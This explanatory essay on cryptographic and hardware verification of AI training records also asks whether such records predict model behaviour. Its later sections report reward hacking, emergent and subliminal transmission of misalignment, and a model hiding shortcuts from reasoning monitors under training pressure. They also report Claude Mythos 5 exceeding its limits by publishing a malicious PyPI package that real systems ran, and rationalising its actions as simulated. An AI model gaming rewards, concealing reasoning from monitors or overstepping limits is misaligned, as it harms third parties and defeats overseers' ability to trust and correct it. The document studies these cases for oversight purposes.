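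Cryptographers can do something similar for almost any calculation. The developer, which plays the part of the friend, writes the calculation as a very long list of equations and proves that it knows hidden numbers, such as a model's weights, that satisfy them all. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists four properties that such a proof should have. An honest developer can always produce one, a dishonest developer has only a negligible chance of proving something false, the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true, and checking the proof takes much less work than repeating the calculation.

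It may seem odd that anyone can check a calculation with less work than it takes to do it. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a developer says that multiplying table A by table B gives table C. A verifier can pick a random list of numbers *r* and compare

A × (B × r) with C × r.

If C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. For tables with 16,384 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about 4.4 trillion individual multiplications, while the check takes about 800 million. The check is called Freivalds' algorithm, and proof systems use more elaborate versions of the idea.

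The shortcut needs exact arithmetic, but AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Most proof systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers first, so their proofs apply to the converted copy, which behaves slightly differently from the original. The difference is usually minor for a single answer, but it matters more in training because small differences grow from step to step.

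Producing the proof is also slow. Liang and colleagues report that one system, Kaizen, took 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image-recognition model with about 10 million weights. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take almost three years. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes a faster system, zkDL, which took less than a second to prove each step for a network of about the same size. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, proving one step for a model with 405 billion weights could still take 11 hours.

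*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular use, the natural place to start. Companies often leave the original weights unchanged and train only a small add-on, so there is much less to prove. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that a system called VeriLoRA proved one step of this kind of training for a model with 13 billion weights in about 250 seconds. If a supplier adapted a public model to the hospital's records in 1,000 steps, it could prove them all in about 70 hours on similar equipment. The hospital would then know how the supplier had changed the model, but not how the original developer had trained it.

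### Proving a score instead of a history

Because proofs of training take so much computation, Liang and colleagues left the training out. They call their system, zkLLMPoT, a "proof of training", but it proves a finished model's test score. The order of events is crucial to this proof.

1. The auditor decides how to score the test and what score would be acceptable.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
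3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on them and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights give the score it reports.
5. The auditor checks the proof.

The developer can't train the model to suit the test, because it has to commit to the weights before it sees the test. It can't swap in a better-behaved model either, because the proof would fail. If customers could match the commitment to the model they were using, they would also know that the score belonged to that model. By contrast, the score Meta advertised for Llama 4 Maverick came from a different version than the one people downloaded.

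Producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds on one chip for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking it always took less than half a second. These times cover only the main operations in the model. Liang and colleagues timed the operations separately on artificial data of the right size and added up the results, rather than timing a complete proof about a real model.

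Making the commitment took another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models, but a developer has to do this only once per model. The time was roughly proportional to model size, at 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights. At that rate, a model with 405 billion weights would take 14 to 16 hours, far less than the time it takes to train one.

Each proof covered a single text of 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words, and many patients' records are much longer. For the model with 13 billion weights, proving the results for 3,000 texts of that length would take about four and a half days on one chip. By default, the system calculates the probability the model assigns to a given text and doesn't grade summaries the model has written. The hospital's auditor could supply a record with two summaries, one of which omits an allergy, and have the developer prove which one the model assigns the higher probability.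 That would be useful evidence, but less direct than having doctors read the model's own summaries.

A proven score shows little about how the developer trained the model. Suppose a developer says it trained its model on medical research. Liang and colleagues cite a published experiment in which such training raised the typical probability a model gave to the correct word in biomedical text from about 27% to 37%. A proven figure of 37% would be consistent with the developer's claim, but also with many other training histories. Two models could get the same score on every text the auditor sends, even if the developer had trained only one of them on 1,000 secret documents about a drug. Liang and colleagues caution against reading such a proof as a guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

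| Method | What it can establish | What makes it more expensive | Largest model in these examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording every step and replaying some | The recorded steps produced these weights, unless the replays missed a false one | More steps, or replaying a larger share of them | 2 billion weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | The recorded steps produced these weights | More steps and more weights | 13 billion weights, for one step of training an add-on |
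| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | These weights get this score on these texts | More texts and longer ones | 13 billion weights, for the main operations |

### Could it work for the largest models?

Baker, Kulp and colleagues estimated in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who quote this estimate, proposed a design in June 2026 that they expect to add only 2% to 10%. They think a working proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, around mid-2029.

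Much of the saving comes from combining zero-knowledge proofs with random checks. During training, the developer's chips build Merkle trees from some of each layer's inputs and outputs, and publish only the root hash of each tree. An auditor later picks a training step and asks about some of the numbers in it. The developer repeats the step on its own chips and gives a zero-knowledge proof that those numbers match both the published hashes and the procedure it committed to. The proof follows the chips' actual rounding, so it doesn't need a whole-number version of the model.

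The formula for replayed steps also applies to sampled numbers. If 1% of the numbers in a table are wrong and the auditor samples 4,605 of them, the chance of missing every wrong one is about 1 in 100 billion billion. If only 0.01% are wrong, the auditor would miss all of them 63% of the time.

The two cost estimates are therefore not directly comparable, because the old one was for methods that prove every operation and the new one is for proving a small sample. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that even a sampled proof of one full step, for a model with 405 billion weights, would take 1,024 chips about seven hours and cost $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps of a run this way would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the assumed cost of training. In their example budget of $326,000, an auditor asks for only ten full steps, plus more than 10,000 smaller checks. If 300 of the 100,000 steps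 were false, the ten full steps would have only a 3% chance of including one of them. The smaller checks would raise the chance of detection by an amount that depends on what the developer had falsified.

The design makes more sense for its main purpose, which is to help governments enforce limits on the total computation that goes into a model. Large violations are easy to catch. If a developer secretly used α times as much data as it declared, and the auditor checks the data in *Q* random places, the chance of catching it is

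1 − (1/α)^Q.

Seven checks are enough for a 99% chance of catching a developer that used twice the declared data, and 49 are enough if it used 10% more. If it used only 0.01% more, the auditor would need about 46,000 checks. A government that cares about the size of a training run can ignore such a small addition, but the hospital can't, because it might be worried about a few documents on one drug.

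All these figures are projections. The main part Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured was the slowdown from making the chips add numbers in a fixed order, so that a replay gives exactly the same result. Training a model with 7 billion weights slowed by 1.6% to 8.2%, with the larger delays for longer texts. They list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of a full training step for a language model in the arithmetic that AI chips normally use, even for a model with a million weights. If that proved impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

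The design also doesn't yet cover two techniques that many leading models depend on. A mixture-of-experts model has many parts and sends each word to only a few of them, so nobody knows in advance which calculations a step will involve. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, which don't exist when the developer commits to the training data. A proof that left out reinforcement learning would miss much of the training that shapes how a model treats its users. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues sketch ways to handle both techniques.

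### Why the record needs an outside witness

The developer supplies every hash in such a record, so the record can be consistent but false. A developer could train a model on any data, then construct the record of an innocent run that ends in the same weights. Attackers managed something like this against the first replay schemes, and nobody has proved that the later defences make it impossible. A developer could also leave out the first 100,000 steps of a 200,000-step run, and every step that a verifier replayed would still be correct.

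Publishing each entry as soon as the step is finished makes it harder to invent a record afterwards. But the verifier would still have to trust the developer about what else the chips had been doing.

An auditor can check the developer's training record with a network tap, a device that copies the data passing through a cable. Training a large model takes many computers, which exchange huge amounts of data at every step. The tap hashes these data as they pass. When the auditor later asks about a step, the developer has to rerun it and show that the rerun produces exactly the data that the tap hashed. An invented step would have no matching traffic. The auditor can also count the exchanges, which requires no cryptography. If the tap recorded 200,000 rounds but the training record lists 100,000 steps, something is wrong.

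Some network cards could do the same job as the taps by running signed software. Many data centres already have these cards, so they would be easier to install, but the auditor would have to trust the card's maker. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the cards weaker against a powerful adversary and want auditors to own the taps eventually.

A tap on the cables between computers can't capture data that move between chips inside one computer. The data it does capture are raw bytes, and the sending software arranges the model's numbers in ways that depend on its settings, so someone still has to work out which bytes correspond to which numbers. The tap would have to hash more than 400 gigabits per second. Outsiders would also have to be able to inspect its design, because otherwise they would be trusting another system they can't check.

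Honest developers might also fail some checks because chips occasionally make random errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run of the size they consider would contain between 100 and 1,000 such errors. An auditor who treated every mismatch as fraud would sometimes accuse an honest developer, but ignoring mismatches would make fraud easier to hide. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to distinguish random errors from fraud.

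Baker and colleagues describe six ways countries could check each other's AI development: taps, security features inside chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. They conclude that each could provide meaningful evidence on its own, but that many of the technical devices have yet to be built or tested against people trying to defeat them.

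They also treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task, because a tap monitors only the cables it is attached to. A government enforcing a limit on computation would need to know about every data centre, since the developer could train a second model somewhere else. The hospital doesn't need to know about a second model if it can match its own to the record. It would only need to be sure that the developer had not started the recorded training from weights trained elsewhere.

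## Would a proven training record show how the model will behave?

Suppose a developer publishes a complete record of how it trained a model, including all the data, and anyone can confirm that the record is true. A hospital checks that the model it uses to summarise patients' notes is the one in the record's last entry. The hospital now knows exactly how the model was trained, but it still has to work out how the model will summarise the notes of a patient with a rare allergy.

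### What a true record rules out

With such a record, the hospital would know that the developer had not trained the model on 1,000 secret documents about one manufacturer's drugs, or added an unannounced stage of training after the safety tests. An auditor could search the data for planted examples, knowing that the developer had not withheld any of it.

How much a proven training record lowers the chance of a serious fault depends on what causes the faults. Suppose again that 10% of models have one, and that only faulty models have undeclared training. If undeclared training caused half of the faults, a proven record would lower the chance to 50 in 950, or about 5.3%. If it caused a tenth of them, the chance would fall only to about 9.1%. Nobody knows the real share, but several well-documented faults came from training that the people responsible could have declared in full.

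In principle, someone with the record and the host's settings could work out how the model will behave. The recorded steps produce the weights, which, together with those settings, determine how probable each answer is for any input. But nobody can calculate these probabilities for every input. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 words and parts of words, there are 10⁵⁰ possible inputs that are only ten items long.

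To predict a model's behaviour from its training record, people need a theory that links training to behaviour. Glassmakers know that cooling the surface of hot glass quickly makes it tougher, so a manufacturing record helps a buyer predict whether a pane will shatter. A pharmacist can rely on the record of a batch of pills because clinical trials tested pills made to the same recipe. Developers have no comparably reliable theory for language models, and each new model is made to a largely new recipe.

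Even researchers inside a company can be wrong about which part of training matters. A team at Google DeepMind found that most of Gemini's safety-related properties seemed to come from pre-training combined with fine-tuning on example answers. Later stages such as reinforcement learning seemed to matter less, which the team had not expected. The team cautioned that this might not hold for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini.

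### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes makes it misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the best-known example, a model trained to write code with security flaws becomes misaligned on other subjects too. Someone who read the training data would expect insecure code, but might not think to test the model's medical advice.

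The damage is also much worse on some questions than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried changing the learning schedule, but found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned. However, a model's internal activity as it read the test questions before the narrow training helped predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. So some forecasting seems possible, but it requires access to the model as well as a description of its training.

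Anthropic measured a related effect in a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to reward hack, meaning to score well without doing a task as intended. It put this version in a simplified simulation of the July attack on Hugging Face, where the model could not complete its task honestly. It attacked in 38% of runs (margin of error roughly 26% to 52%). The ordinary Opus 4.8 and seven other Claude models never attacked.

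That margin suggests about 50 runs. If each of the other models also had about 50, seeing no attacks would still be consistent with a true attack rate of up to about 6%. The behaviour also spread less far than in the insecure code example, because attacking Hugging Face was itself a way to cheat at the task. A reader of the training record might have guessed that a model trained to cheat would go further, but could not have calculated how often it would.

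### Traits hidden in ordinary-looking data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from data that never mention it, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, and it sometimes became fond of cats too.

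The same method can also pass on misalignment. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the researchers made a misaligned teacher by training GPT-4.1 on insecure code. Besides their usual filtering, they removed any of its answers that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 or 911. Training on the remaining numbers could still make a student misaligned.

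A toy model with two weights shows how this can happen. It answers number questions with the sum of its weights, and a question about cats with the first weight alone. A teacher and a student both start as copies of this model with weights of 1 and 1. Training the teacher to like cats raises its first weight to 3, so it now answers 4 to number questions, while the student still answers 2. Training the student to answer 4 as well raises both its weights equally, to 2 and 2. Its answer about cats therefore rises from 1 to 2, closer to the teacher's 3, although it was trained only on number questions.

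A student that started with weights of 0 and 6 would end with −1 and 5, and its answer about cats would move away from the teacher's. Real models are far more complicated, but Cloud and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same model or a very similar one. The same harmless-looking file can therefore affect two models differently. A verifier who reads every document in a training record also needs to know which model wrote the machine-generated ones and what that model was like.

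Subliminal learning may be narrower than it first appeared. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on. Researchers had found the effect in several OpenAI models, a Qwen model and one of Google's small Gemma models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether it uses LoRA. A full training record would include the fine-tuning method. If the explanation is right, a hospital could worry less about subliminal learning in a model whose developer had trained all the weights.

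### Pressure on a model's written reasoning

Training can have effects that a developer doesn't notice until it looks for them. METR had asked Anthropic about training pressure on its models' written reasoning, and Google has measured what such pressure can do. Google looked for reward hacks (shortcuts) in a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

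Over the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the scoring system could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop.

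Before analysing the run, Google could have truthfully reported that the model mentioned shortcuts less and less. A proven training record would have helped by showing that the scoring system took the model's reasoning as input. An alert verifier could have spotted the danger from that, but would still have had to examine the model's solutions to learn what the model had done.

Such pressure doesn't always have the same effect, and developers can apply it by accident. In some of the training for recent OpenAI models, the programs that scored answers could also see the reasoning. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the outside AI safety group Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against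 the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic made a similar mistake in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that this was at least the company's second such incident.

### Anthropic's failed security tests

The models that broke into real systems during Anthropic's security tests had been told they had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a faulty set-up had left the connection open without the knowledge of Anthropic or Irregular, which built the tests. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it.

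In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, largely because the models had written that their targets were simulated. By September it had changed its mind, after rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that the company had relied too heavily on the model's account of what it believed.

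Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and knew what had gone into each. One included early exercises that taught the model to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. The other left them out and also penalised unnecessary questions to users. The second version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

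Anthropic now thinks that removing the exercises was a mistake. It later resumed training from a copy of the model saved midway through reinforcement learning, adding more exercises of this kind. It scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, and the average was about 5.2 at the midpoint, 4.1 for the released model and 2.8 for the version with more exercises. A public training record would have shown that the exercises were missing, but outsiders would have had to run a similar experiment to find out how much this mattered.

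The tests before release gave no warning because none combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the situation was simulated or real. When Anthropic later built such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The rates in ordinary use are probably much lower, since the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models were also right that this test was a simulation.

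This account comes from Anthropic, which would look worse if it had known about the problem in advance. But Anthropic also admits that it removed useful exercises, which reflects badly on the company. It has signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

### Can a proof of training become an excuse?

To make a claim about AI checkable by computer, researchers in verifiable AI have to simplify a complicated governance problem. *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) argues that the assumptions behind these simplifications are unexamined and often wrong, which leaves loopholes for dishonest developers and leads people to trust the results too much.

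A hospital wants to know whether a model is safe for its patients, but cryptography can only show whether certain data produced certain weights. If the model fails to mention a patient's allergy, the developer could respond with a valid proof that it trained the model as declared. If a court or regulator accepted this proof as a defence, the developer would have less reason to look for faults. A dishonest developer could also declare data it knew to be harmful, such as numbers generated by a misaligned model, and count on nobody recognising the danger.

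The objection is weaker when the claim is about the training itself. A proven training record is the right evidence for whether a developer stayed within a government's limit on computation, or whether a company trained on medical records that patients had refused to let it use.

A training record also helps testers narrow down the possible causes of a fault. When Anthropic searched for the cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, it found mild forms in 3.4% of training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late. If the training had directly rewarded the habit, the rate would probably have risen. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused bad conduct by reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. These episodes were concentrated in tasks with mock websites and applications, some of which had no working solution. Anthropic found no single root cause, but it ended with far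 fewer possible causes than it started with. The outsiders who investigated the Alibaba model's attempted upload to Beijing had no training data, so they could not narrow the causes this way.

A shorter list matters because testers can't try everything. Suppose a hidden behaviour could have any one of 10,000 equally likely triggers, and a tester has time to try 100. The chance of finding the right one is 1%. If the tester could use the training data to choose which 100 to try, the chance might rise to, say, 50%. Subliminal learning limits this approach, because the data may contain no clue that a person would recognise.

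The hospital does not have to accept a proof of training as a defence, whichever side of this argument is right. Its contract could make the developer pay for harm from missed allergies even if the training record was accurate, and could also require the developer to hand over the record so an investigator could look for the cause.
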